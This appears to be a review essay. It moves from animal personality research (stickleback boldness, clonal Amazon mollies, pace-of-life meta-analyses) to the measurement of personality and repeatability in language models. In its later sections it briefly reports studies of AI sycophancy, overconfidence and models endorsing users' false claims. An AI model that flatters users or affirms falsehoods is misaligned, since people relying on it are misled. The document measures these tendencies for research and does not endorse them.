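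Some experiments look at individual links in a feedback loop. Planas-Sitjà and Ioannou did this with 42 wild-caught sticklebacks in *State-behaviour feedbacks between boldness and food intake shape escape responses in fish*. Each fish took three tests, two days apart, in a tank with a refuge at one end and a dish of bloodworms at the other. When the fish reached the dish, a tracking program made a model heron lunge toward it, either almost at once or after ten seconds of feeding. The researchers measured boldness by how soon a fish left the refuge, and this measure had a repeatability of 0.37 (interval 0.03 to 0.62).

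Bolder fish ate more, both before and after the attack. Among fish that had eaten the same amount, bolder ones fled sooner. But fish that had eaten more fled later, whether bold or shy. The two effects were about equal in size, so a fish one standard deviation bolder than average would lose most of its advantage if it also ate one standard deviation more. Food therefore seems to make boldness more dangerous in the short term, whereas the positive loop requires food to make fish stronger and therefore safer.

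The experiment doesn't show whether this feeds back on boldness. All the fish got as much food as they wanted at the end of each day, which would have evened out differences in hunger before the next test. Only 31 fish triggered the heron, and the results on escape speed come from 39 escapes by 25 fish, so the shyest fish contributed little. The paper calls the correlations between boldness and feeding a behavioral syndrome, but they were raw correlations.

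### Genetically identical fish

Genes could also explain lasting differences, but biologists can remove most genetic variation by studying clones. The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose offspring are genetic copies of their mother. The young need no parental care, so researchers can isolate them at birth.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, divided the broods of seven sisters among three treatments. Some fish lived alone from birth, in compartments that shared water but blocked their view of one another. Others spent their first 7 or 28 days in groups of four. At seven weeks, the researchers measured how far each of 94 fish swam in four open-field tests. Repeatability was about 0.3, close to the average for animals, although the researchers had expected the isolated fish to behave alike.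 Living in a group made no detectable difference to repeatability.

Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, 2022) photographed 26 isolated mollies every three seconds during the day for their first ten weeks to find out when the differences arise. Swimming speed already had a repeatability of 0.65 across the hours of the first day. A fish's speed in its first week also predicted its speed in its tenth, which suggests that the early differences did not only reflect a temporary state, such as the effects of being moved to a new tank.

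The differences then grew with age, as positive feedback predicts. The loop from food to growth to activity is unlikely to be the cause, because body size and growth each explained less than 1% of the variation in speed, and very little together. Each fish also received a standard amount of food in its own compartment, so an active fish had little chance to get more.

Another loop might be responsible, or there might be no loop at all. If each fish's speed changed slightly at random every week and the changes lasted, the fish's speeds would diverge without any feedback. Each fish's behavior would also predict its later behavior better as it aged, as Laskowski and colleagues observed, because each new change would be small compared with the existing differences. Researchers could test the two explanations by checking whether the fish that start fastest also speed up most relative to the others.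 Positive feedback predicts that they will, while random drift predicts no relationship between starting speed and later change.

A larger experiment found that mothers matter more than earlier results suggested. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, tracked 107 mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks. About half lived in water from the tank of a predatory cichlid, which the researchers fed a small molly twice a week. These fish swam slightly more slowly and stayed closer to their refuge, but they differed from one another about as much as fish in clean water did.

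| Source of variance | Swimming speed | Time near refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Differences among mothers | 66% | 2% |
| Differences among fish with the same mother | 6% | 27% |
| Variation within each fish | 28% | 71% |

Laskowski and colleagues had found no effect of the mother on speed, but with only about three fish per mother they could easily have missed one. The new estimate is also imprecise (interval 37% to 89%). The repeatability of speed is about 0.72 when differences among mothers are included and much lower when they are left out, so most of the consistent differences in speed are between families rather than between individuals within a family. Neither a mother's own speed nor her offspring's body size predicted the offspring's speed. The family differences may come from nutrients or hormones in the mother's eggs, or from something else that siblings shared, such as the tank where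 they were born.

Gallagher and colleagues conclude that individuality begins before birth. The effect of mothers on speed supports this, but the repeatability of time spent near the refuge started low and rose over the four weeks. Part of that rise came from a sharp fall in within-individual variance after the first week, as each fish became more consistent.

### Differences without genes or measured states

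The mollies show that animals can differ consistently without genetic differences, not that genes are unimportant in other species. Similar differences appear in genetically uniform fruit flies, inbred mice and clonal aphids, as *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* notes. If neither genes nor measured states explain them, several possibilities remain:

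- Small differences in surroundings, such as water temperature, smells or where the food lands, which feedback may then amplify.
- Influences from the mother, including chemical marks on DNA that change how active a gene is without changing the gene.
- Random events during development, for example in how nerve cells connect.
- States that nobody has measured.

Random differences could be useful. Suppose safe and dangerous years alternate. A bold fish leaves 3 surviving offspring in a safe year and 0.2 in a dangerous one, while a shy fish leaves 1 in either. Over two years, a line of bold fish multiplies by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and a line of shy fish by 1. A line in which a random half of each generation is bold averages 2 offspring per fish in safe years and 0.6 in dangerous ones, so it multiplies by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Both Bierbach and colleagues and Laskowski and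 colleagues raise this possibility for the mollies, whose offspring would otherwise be nearly uniform, but neither experiment tested it. The variation could equally be a harmless by-product of imprecise development.

Whatever starts the differences, something in each fish has to preserve them from week to week. If we called this an unmeasured state and counted it as support for the theory of state-dependent personality, no result could count against the theory. Under the theory's narrower claim, a bold animal is bold because an animal in its state does better by being bold. If two mollies swim at different speeds only because their nerve cells happened to connect differently, and both would do equally well at either speed, the theory doesn't explain the difference between them.

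## The pace-of-life hypothesis and its meta-analytic tests

Species differ in their pace of life. Mice grow quickly, breed within months and die young, while elephants grow slowly, breed late and live for decades. In 2010 Denis Réale and colleagues proposed that individuals within a population differ in a similar way, and that personality is part of the difference. According to this pace-of-life hypothesis, individuals that grow fast, reproduce early and die young should also have high metabolic rates and be bold, active and aggressive. Slow individuals should have the opposite traits. If fast and slow individuals leave about the same number of offspring in the long run, selection will preserve both types, which would explain why animals keep differing in personality.

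### The chain of assumptions

The hypothesis combines several assumptions:

1. Food and energy are limited, so an animal that spends more on growth or reproduction has less left for survival.
2. Individuals resolve this trade-off differently, partly for genetic reasons. Genes that increase growth or fertility should therefore tend to shorten life.
3. Risky behavior serves growth and reproduction at the expense of survival. A bold animal finds more food, but predators are more likely to kill it.
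4. Fast growth and reproduction require a fast metabolism, so bold and active animals should use more energy even at rest.

Even if the pace-of-life hypothesis is correct, the correlation between behavior and lifespan could be weak. Suppose boldness correlates at 0.4 with food intake, food intake at 0.4 with growth, and growth at −0.4 with lifespan. If boldness affects lifespan only through these steps, the two will correlate at about −0.06, and the hypothesis will explain almost none of the variation in boldness. Testing the assumptions separately, as well as the overall pattern, is therefore useful.

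### The overall pattern

In 2018 Royauté, Dochtermann and two colleagues pooled 179 correlations from 42 articles, each between a behavior and either a physiological trait or a life-history trait, such as growth, fertility or lifespan. Positive values are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

| Estimates | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| All | 0.06 |
| Invertebrates | 0.23 |
| Vertebrates | 0.02 |
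| Phenotypic correlations | 0.10 |
| Genetic correlations | −0.09 |
| Females | −0.16 |
| Males | 0.01 |
| Both sexes together | 0.12 |
| Behavior and life history | 0.12 |
| Behavior and physiology | 0.04 |

A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half a percent of the variance, and even the correlation for invertebrates accounts for only about 5%. The negative genetic correlation is a particular problem for a hypothesis that assumes a genetic trade-off. Growth rate and hormone levels fitted the predictions better than other traits, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation in new data.

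The correlation for both sexes together is higher than for either sex alone. This can happen if one sex is both bolder and faster-growing, because the difference between the sexes then adds to the correlation. In *Sex differences in life history, behavior, and physiology along a slow-fast continuum*, Tarka, Guenther and colleagues (2018) looked for such differences in 315 comparisons from 69 species. They expected males to have a faster pace of life, since males can usually reproduce at a higher rate. Overall, males were only about 5% faster, and the interval included zero. The difference was clearer in studies of wild animals (12%) and in species where one male mates with several females (about 19%), so pooling the sexes could inflate the correlation in some species.

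Tarka and colleagues also found that females tended to have the faster adult life history, mostly because they died younger, although the interval for this difference just included zero. Males, if anything, were faster in development and behavior. Under the hypothesis, the same sex should be faster in all of these traits. But comparing male and female averages doesn't show whether a bold male dies sooner than a shy one.

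### Risky behavior and survival

In *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival*, Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä tested whether bolder, more active and more aggressive individuals die sooner. Only three of the 100 papers that reached the last stage of their search reported correlations among individuals, so the team asked other researchers for raw data and fitted bivariate models themselves. This gave them 125 correlations from 24 species.

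| Setting | Mean correlation between risky behavior and survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.20 |
| Wild | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| Laboratory | −0.04 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

The hypothesis predicts a negative relationship between risk-taking and survival. In the wild, where predators should make boldness most dangerous, risk-takers lived longer. Bold animals are easier to recapture, which can make them appear to survive better, but Moiron and colleagues excluded data sets that could have this bias. The difference between wild and laboratory results is harder to interpret, because the wild studies covered mostly birds and small mammals, while the laboratory studies covered almost entirely invertebrates.

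Moiron and colleagues also estimate that behavior accounts for 4.4% of the variance in survival if the direction of the relationship is ignored. Risk-takers may therefore live longer in some populations and die sooner in others, which would not be evidence for a general trade-off.

### Metabolic rate

The prediction about metabolism has more support. Mathot, Dingemanse and Nakagawa, in *The covariance between metabolic rate and behaviour varies across behaviours*, pooled 163 correlations between behavior and metabolic rate at rest, from 48 species. The average was 0.26, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.47. (The figure of 0.04 for physiology in the 2018 meta-analysis also covered other traits, such as hormone levels.)

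Animals with higher metabolic rates were bolder and more dominant, and they foraged more. But metabolic rate had little or no correlation with activity or exploration, which the hypothesis also counts as fast traits. Mathot and colleagues had expected this, because moving around uses energy but also helps an animal find food, so it could leave the animal with more or less energy overall.

This result supports a link between an animal's energy use and the behavior that brings in food. It doesn't show that higher energy use shortens the animal's life, since an animal with a fast metabolism may simply be able to obtain and use more energy.

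### Genetic trade-offs

Chang, Moiron and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption about genes in *What is the meta-analytic evidence for life-history trade-offs*, using 1,356 genetic correlations among survival, growth, body size, speed of maturation and fertility. The hypothesis predicts that the 543 correlations involving survival should be negative, but they averaged 0.19 (interval 0.06 to 0.31). The other 813, which it predicts should be positive, averaged 0.11 with an interval that included zero. Among these, only fast growth and early maturation were clearly correlated in the predicted direction.

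The positive average for survival is uncertain. When Chang and colleagues adjusted for the possibility that small studies report larger effects, the average fell to 0.11 and its interval included zero. Results also varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from about −0.76 to 0.88. The evidence against a general negative correlation is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general positive one.

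The survival evidence also comes from conditions in which trade-offs may be hard to see. About three quarters of the survival estimates came from insects, and about nine tenths from laboratories, where animals can usually eat as much as they like. Chang and colleagues excluded measurements made under starvation because they might mostly reflect stress.

### Whether raw correlations hid the pattern

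Most tests of the hypothesis used raw correlations, which mix differences among individuals with changes within them. This could explain some weak results, but not those for lifespan. An animal has only one lifespan, so lifespan has no within-individual variance, and the earlier formula for the phenotypic correlation reduces to:

r(phenotypic) = r(among) × √R

If the behavior's repeatability, R, is 0.37, the raw correlation is 61% as strong as the among-individual correlation, so a raw correlation of 0.06 would imply an among-individual correlation of only about 0.10. Using raw data makes the relationship look weaker but can't change its sign.

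Metabolic rate varies within individuals, so its raw correlations could be more misleading. Mathot and colleagues compared 122 raw correlations with 41 among-individual ones and found a difference of 0.003 (interval −0.17 to 0.17). The reanalysis of survival also separated among-individual from within-individual variation and did not find the predicted trade-off. The argument that raw correlations hide the relationships the hypothesis predicts has so far failed these tests.

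A related suggestion is that opposite correlations in males and females cancel out. Joynson, Beckmann and Biro (2026), in *Does (co-)variation between boldness and growth differ between sexes?*, tested this in 158 pillbugs, small crustaceans that roll into a ball when threatened. They measured boldness by how long an animal took to unroll, scheduled eight of these tests for each animal, and weighed each one four times over three months. They expected faster-growing males to be bolder, because males search for mates, and faster-growing females to be shyer, because large females have more offspring to protect.

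The correlation between boldness and growth was 0.25 in males (interval −0.06 to 0.53) and 0.05 in females (−0.20 to 0.30). Joynson and colleagues treat the male result as some support for the hypothesis, but its interval includes zero, and the difference between the sexes was not significant.

### Differences in how much food animals acquire

A stronger defense, which Van Noordwijk and de Jong set out in 1986, is that some animals get more food than others and can put more into everything. Suppose an animal divides its food between reproduction and survival, so that any food used for one is unavailable for the other. In a population of four, two animals put 40% of their food into reproduction and two put in 60%. Within each pair, one animal may get more food than the other.

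| Units of food per animal | Correlation between spending on reproduction and on survival |
|---|---|
| 10 for all | −1 |
| 8 or 12 | −0.02 |
| 5 or 15 | 0.67 |

All the animals face the same trade-off, but it is visible only when they get similar amounts of food. Differences in food intake could also explain the positive genetic correlations if the ability to obtain food is heritable.

Researchers can test this argument by controlling what animals eat. *How resource acquisition influences the detection of trade-offs* describes an experiment in which researchers gave male Australian field crickets a continuous range of diets, then sampled the results to represent populations with different distributions of food intake. They found trade-offs between some traits, but the distribution of intake had no systematic effect on how strong the trade-offs looked. This is evidence against the argument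 in one species, though the experiment concerned traits such as immune function, not personality.

Even if unequal food does hide trade-offs, the pace-of-life hypothesis may not explain personality. Laskowski, Moiron and Niemelä point out in *Integrating Behavior in Life-History Theory* that current theory is unclear about whether behavior affects how many resources an animal acquires or how it divides them. If boldness mainly brings in more food, bold animals could both reproduce more and live longer, which would fit the results from the wild. But shy animals would then do worse in both respects, and the hypothesis would no longer explain why selection hasn't removed them.

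### Predictions that depend on ecology

Montiglio, Dammhahn and colleagues (2018), in *The pace-of-life syndrome revisited*, argue that the predicted correlations should appear only under certain conditions, depending on factors such as the type of predation, how hard food is to obtain, and how a species manages its energy. Their co-author Réale first proposed the hypothesis for individuals.

This is reasonable biology, but it can make the hypothesis compatible with any result. In energy management, for example, an animal with a high resting metabolic rate might have less energy left for costly activities, the same amount, or more because it can also take in more food. The correlation between metabolic rate and costly behavior would then be negative, zero, or positive, respectively. Mathot and colleagues note that few studies measure which possibility applies to their species. If researchers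 choose one only after seeing the correlation, any result will seem to fit the hypothesis.

Mathot and colleagues tested a more specific version of the hypothesis. They predicted that metabolic rate and behavior would be more closely linked when animals struggle to meet their energy needs, but found no detectable difference in the strength of the link between breeding and non-breeding animals, or between free-living and captive ones.

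Darmis and Guenther (2026), in *Evidence for Environment‐Specific Pace‐of‐Life Syndromes*, tested the role of food directly. They followed 344 female house mice in four large enclosures, two with standard food and two with food containing 14% more energy per gram. They predicted that behavior would be more closely linked to pace of life on standard food, where energy is harder to obtain.

On standard food, females that made more trips into an unfamiliar cage had a faster pace of life (correlation 0.61, interval 0.03 to 0.97), as the hypothesis predicts. On rich food, this link was absent, but females that covered more distance in an open-field test had a slower pace of life (correlation 0.61, interval 0.14 to 0.96). Darmis and Guenther suggest that this is asset protection, with these females putting survival ahead of early breeding.

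These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Only about 120 females took each test, and most took it once. Darmis and Guenther estimated twelve correlations, and two had intervals that excluded zero. If there were no real relationships and the estimates were independent, two or more intervals would exclude zero about 12% of the time.

Their measure of pace is also partly circular. They included only females that had raised young, so a female that first conceived at eight months must have lived at least that long. Late breeding and long life would therefore go together even without a trade-off. Growth rate has a similar problem. Mice grow fastest when young, so a female that died early would have a high average growth rate.

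Comparisons of populations are no more consistent. *Ecological conditions drive pace-of-life syndromes* compared two populations of mosquitofish under identical laboratory conditions. The population with the slower life history was bolder and more active and had a higher metabolic rate, the reverse of the usual prediction. Correlations among individuals matched the hypothesis in the slow-growing population but not in the fast-growing one. In *No Evidence for Pace of Life Evolution Along Elevational Gradients*, Sahlean and Martin pooled studies of lizards and snakes at different elevations and concluded that the hypothesis was not a useful guide to how populations of a species differ.

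Researchers can test a hypothesis that depends on ecology if they state in advance which conditions should produce which correlations. Darmis and Guenther did this for standard food, and one of their three behaviors fitted the prediction. They had expected rich food to weaken the correlations, so asset protection is an after-the-fact explanation of the rich-food result. To test it, researchers would have to predict the same result in new enclosures and measure pace of life without assuming the answer.

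## What counts as an individual language model

To estimate repeatability (R), researchers have to know which scores belong to the same individual. This is easy for a cricket, which has one body that a researcher can mark, but harder for a language model. Its developer may run the same weights in many conversations at once, under different system prompts, and later put new weights behind the same product name. Researchers have to decide whether the individual is the weights, the weights with a particular system prompt, a single conversation, or the product, and their choice affects both the value of R and what "personality" means.

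### Candidate units

Philosophers have mostly asked where a mind would begin and end if language models had one. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates. Hardware is a poor candidate because a single processor can handle many conversations at once, and successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in different states. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think a stronger candidate is one model's activity within one conversation, so a conversation that switches models partway would contain two individuals. Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates because he thinks too little connects one step of the computation to the next.

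Behavioral ecologists don't need to settle this dispute. They need a unit that they can identify and measure more than once, whether or not it has a mind. There are five obvious candidates:

- A developer's model family, such as all versions of Claude. Personality would be a house style that survives from one version to the next.
- One set of weights. Personality would be the tendencies that training produced, averaged over prompts and users.
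- Weights with a particular system prompt or persona (a character that the prompt assigns). Personality would be the character that users of one product meet.
- One conversation. Personality would be whatever stays the same from the first reply to the last, including the effects of what the user said.
- One sampled answer. This can't have a repeatability, because it occurs only once. Scoring the same text again tests the scorer.

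A conversation can carry a lasting state of its own. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation that had gradually led the model Qwen 3 32B to present itself as conscious. A model stores intermediate results as it processes text and uses them to produce later text. The researchers altered the stored results for the model's earlier replies but left the words unchanged, then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a language model every time. This preliminary result from one model shows that the state of a conversation can shape later replies. If the weights are the individual, such a state is temporary, like a fish's hunger, because a new conversation starts without it.

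Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge the objection that personas are more like personalities than like individuals. If a researcher treats personas as individuals and tells one to be cheerful and another to be gloomy, a consistent difference in cheerfulness shows mainly that the model follows instructions.

Biologists identify a wild bird by a mark such as a leg ring, not by how boldly it behaves. The distinction matters for language models because, as Loi (2026) explains in *This Is So Claude!*, people may recognize a reply as typical of Claude without knowing what produced it. Another model can imitate Claude, and Claude can follow an instruction to write differently. A recognizable character may be real without identifying the individual that has it. Researchers therefore need an identifier that doesn't depend on behavior, such as a version number, the exact text of a system prompt or the record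 of a conversation.

### Four values of R from the same data

Suppose researchers score many replies for friendliness and find a total variance of 10. Differences among model families contribute 2, among models within a family 1, among personas on the same model 2, and among conversations with the same persona 1. Random sampling within a conversation contributes the other 4.

| The individual is | Among-individual variance | R as a share of the total |
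|---|---|---|
| A model, with family differences included | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.3 |
| A model, compared only within its family | 1 | 0.1 |
| A model with a persona | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | 0.5 |
| A conversation | 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 0.6 |

The same data give four values of R. The 0.3 is a multi-cluster repeatability, like one for nestlings that includes the differences between nests. When family differences are included, R cannot fall as the unit gets narrower, because the variance among conversations includes the variance among the personas, models and families they belong to. Those larger groups account for 5 of the 6 units of variance among conversations, so the high R for conversations is not a reason to choose them as the individuals.

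A study's design also limits which value of R it can estimate. A researcher who gives many personas to a single model can't observe differences among models or families. The variance among personas is then 2 of the remaining 7, so R is 0.29 instead of 0.5.

Users of a language model can change the sampling variance with a setting called temperature, which controls how often the program picks less probable text. If a researcher lowered the temperature until the sampling variance was zero and nothing else changed, the four values in the table would become 0.5, 0.17, 0.83 and 1. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that lowering the temperature hides uncertainty instead of removing it. A program that always picks the most probable text will repeat its answer even if another answer is almost as probable.

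### Variance shares in real models

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten versions of the prompt and collected 100 samples for each combination of model and prompt, or 12,000 in all. They measured fluency, which is the number of ideas, and used an automated system to score the ideas' originality.

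| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated samples | 10.6% | 33.7% |

If the individual is the model, repeatability (R) is 0.41 for originality and 0.51 for fluency. If the individual is a model with a particular prompt, all variance except that between repeated samples counts as among-individual variance, and R is 0.89 for originality and 0.66 for fluency. Which behavior looks more repeatable therefore depends on how the individual is defined.

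These shares also depend on the prompts. Four of the ten prompts were minor variations on the basic one, such as a rewording or added spelling errors, and they made no significant difference to originality. Most of the prompt effect came from larger changes, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. That prompt tripled the variance among models, from 0.037 with the basic prompt to 0.112. Grok 4.1 ranked first in originality with that prompt but as low as eleventh with others, while Gemini 3 Pro was always first or second.

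Haase and colleagues used each provider's default settings and service, so the "model" share reflects those as well as the weights. It also includes differences among model families. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 each listed more than 150 ideas on average, compared with about 14 for Gemini 3 Pro, so part of the 51.3% share for fluency probably reflects differences between developers.

Repeated runs can look much more consistent in other tasks. In tests of reasoning, *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6% of the variance to differences between repeated runs of the same model. But another 26.7% is unexplained, and presumably includes random variation in single answers that averages out over a whole run.

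In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated R by treating each persona as an individual. They assembled 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, such as age, country and political views, and had eight models write three self-introductions for each. They then measured seven features of the wording, including length, hedging and emotional language. Average R ranged from 0.17 for MiniMax-M2-Her to 0.51 for Qwen3-4B. The mean across the models was about 0.31, close to the 0.37 that biologists quote for animal behavior. But each estimate compares personas within one model, so it corresponds to the 0.29 in the invented example, not the 0.5.

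Qwen3-4B's high value is also less impressive because about 14% of its introductions opened with the same sentence frame, and Xiao and colleagues link its consistency to this reliance on templates. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) avoids relying on R alone by also reporting the variances among and within personas separately, each relative to the variance among matched human respondents.

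A persona study includes the persona's description in every prompt, which is like always testing each cricket at its own burrow. The resulting consistency is pseudo-repeatability if the individual is the weights alone, but genuine repeatability if the description is part of the individual.

Researchers who write the personas also decide how much they differ. Xiao and colleagues gave their personas a personality questionnaire and compared those assigned a high level of a trait with those assigned a low level. In the models that followed the assignments most closely, the two groups differed by more than six standard deviations. Psychologists call a difference of two standard deviations "huge" in humans. A population this polarized would have a high R even if each persona's answers varied a good deal.

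Multiple-choice questions can produce even higher values. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) simulated 340 survey respondents and ran each ten times on two questions. R was 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini, and between 0.97 and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. A choice among a few options leaves less room for variation than several paragraphs of text. Every run also used the same prompt, so these figures show only that identical input gives nearly identical answers, not that a simulated respondent would answer a reworded question the same way.

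### Prompts as a source of error

Psychologists developed generalizability theory to divide measurement error among several sources, such as the questions, the raters and the occasion. Messing applies it to language models and treats prompt wording as a random source of error, because the researcher could have used many other wordings. Repeated sampling doesn't remove this error. If P is the variance due to prompts and S the variance due to sampling, a model's average over v prompts with n samples each has an error variance of:

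P/v + S/(vn)

For originality in the study by Haase and colleagues, P is 36.4 + 12.1 = 48.5 for a single model, and S is 10.6. A researcher who samples one prompt 100 times gets an error variance of 48.5 + 0.1 = 48.6. Ten prompts with ten samples each also require 100 answers, but the error variance is only 4.85 + 0.11, or about 5. (If every model gets the same prompts, the effect they share cancels out of comparisons between models, and only the 12.1 for particular combinations matters.)

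Prompt error can be small. Messing found that prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in average scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test, while differences among the questions accounted for about 80%. In a test of whether replies were safe, the choice of language model to grade them accounted for 43.8% of the variance, more than any other source. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, but differences in how graders responded to particular wordings added 12.4%. Researchers who use a language model to score personality should therefore vary the grader as well as the prompt.

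Averaging over prompts makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. Messing requires alternative versions to keep the task, content and answer format constant. Correcting a spelling error does this, but telling a model that it is uniquely creative arguably changes the task. A researcher might treat that instruction as a new situation, so that the model's response counts as plasticity, or as a persona that helps define the individual. The variance shares can't show which treatment is right.

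### Repeated samples and related models

Researchers can easily collect thousands of answers from one model, but this doesn't give them a sample of thousands of individuals. Analyzing the answers as if they came from independent participants is pseudoreplication, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025). Answers from separate conversations may be independent draws from one model's distribution, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out, but they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. More samples improve the estimates of that model's average and within-individual variance, but they don't show how much models differ from one another.

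*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) deals with this problem by calculating its uncertainty intervals from 12 matched personas rather than from the repeated calls, whose answers were almost identical (R = 0.997).

Researchers usually test few models, so their estimates of the variance among models are very uncertain. The table shows the 95% interval for the true variance as a multiple of the estimate, assuming the individuals are independent, their averages are normally distributed, and the researchers measured each average precisely.

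| Number of individuals | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.39 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| 39 | 0.67 | 1.7 |

The last row is for a study of average size for Bell and colleagues' meta-analysis. Lin suggests using at least 20 models to get stable variance estimates. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six. It attributed 36%, 49% and 4% of the variance in three outcomes to differences between models, but warned that these figures are only indicative.

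Haase and colleagues report a much narrower interval, 40.3% to 41.6%, for the share of variance in originality that is due to the model. But they calculated it by resampling answers from the same 12 models and ten prompts, so it describes only those models and prompts. For models in general, the limits for 12 individuals would give a range of about 25% to 67%, even if the other variances were known exactly.

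Those limits are still too narrow if the models are related. In the invented example, the variance among families is 2 and the variance among models within a family is 1, so two models from the same family correlate at 2/3. If researchers test four models from each of three families, the variance of the overall average is 2/3 + 1/12 = 0.75. The average of four unrelated models would have the same variance, (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75, so the twelve related models give no more precision than four unrelated ones.

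Models from the same family tend to resemble one another. *PhyloLM* (2024) built family trees from models' outputs, and the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models formed distinct branches. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 14% to 34% of the differences in scores on one benchmark to the developer. That benchmark measures ability, and the share for friendliness or caution could be higher or lower.

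Models from different companies can also be related. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, partly on purpose and partly because they can't easily filter it out. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) cite evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. They conclude that the number of models, providers or families is a poor guide to whether the models will fail independently. Their own study compared all 703 pairs of 38 models. Because each model appeared in 37 pairs, they calculated uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs.

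Adding a family term to the statistical model therefore solves only part of the problem. Biologists can use pedigrees to account for relatedness among animals, and a tree like the one in *PhyloLM* might serve a similar purpose for language models. But that tree is built from the models' outputs rather than from records of parentage, so using it to correct a study of behavior could remove some of the differences the study is meant to measure.

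### Replaced versions

A provider can also change a model between two tests without announcing it. Lin cites substantial changes in GPT-4's performance on several benchmarks between March and June 2023, and advises researchers to record the exact version and date. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that starts as one version of Claude and gradually receives new weights, a modified system prompt and new conversations.

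If the weights are the individual, an update replaces one individual with another, and researchers shouldn't pool scores from before and after it. If the product or family is the individual, the update is a change within that individual, which lowers repeatability (R). Either choice is defensible, but R will be hard to interpret if researchers don't know that an update occurred. A fixed set of weights doesn't age, so with the same prompts and settings, its long-term repeatability should equal its short-term repeatability. In animals, long-term repeatability is usually lower.

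### Dispositions that every model shares

If ten models each endorse a user's false claim in 30% of conversations, R is zero, as it was for the fish that all froze for about ten seconds. People who rely on these models would still want to know that rate. Similar training data and methods could produce many such shared tendencies, so researchers need to report the population average as well as R.

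*Machine individuality* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate shared tendencies from individual ones. Language models rated the same words repeatedly on 14 scales. The analysis divided the variance in ratings into four parts: differences among words that the models agree about, each model's tendency to rate all words high or low, each model's deviations on particular words, and noise. A disposition shared by all the models would appear in the overall average or in the agreed differences among words, neither of which contributes to R for models.

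The study calls a model's tendency to rate everything high or low "bias", and looks for individuality in how its ratings of particular words depart from that tendency. An ecologist would normally treat a lasting difference in average level as personality, and the word-by-word departures as something like Mischel's if–then signatures. The study's label makes sense for ratings, because a model that gives every word a high score may only be favoring one end of the scale. Repeating the same ratings can't distinguish this response bias from a real difference in how the models judge words.

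## How consistently language models behave across contexts

Researchers have mostly studied the personality of language models with questionnaires written for people. In the studies so far, a model's answers often don't match its behavior, so researchers can't rely on the answers instead of recording what the model does.

### Self-reports compared with behavior

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave two questionnaires to 12 models that developers had trained to follow instructions. One measures the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other measures self-regulation, which includes self-control and the pursuit of goals. They then tested the same models on tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

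- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
- Social bias: the model pairs names typical of different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice, once when answering and once on review. Overconfidence and disagreement between the two ratings both count against it.
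- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with an opposing opinion from a user.

Each model took every test 27 times, under three system prompts and three temperatures with three repeats of each.

Research on people predicts how each trait should relate to behavior on each task, for example that extraverts should take more risks. In language models, only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the largest models did better. The direction matched in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only the last figure was clearly above chance. Prompting models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on their sycophancy.

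Han and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each language model, so their agreement figures measure whether a single language model's answers and behavior varied together from run to run. The human findings mostly concern differences among people. The study therefore compared within-individual associations in models with among-individual associations in humans, which is a weakness because the two can differ, even in sign. Testing whether models that report more self-control than others also behave with more would require comparing models with one another, and 12 models would be too few.

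*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) scored models from 0 to 100 on 20 behaviors, once from questionnaires and once from choices in concrete scenarios. The two scores differed by 22.7 points on average. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for rash behavior when upset, where models often reported more impulsiveness than they showed. Self-reports are not very accurate for people either. The paper cites a review in which self-reports and behavioral measures of the same human trait correlated at only about 0 to 0.20.

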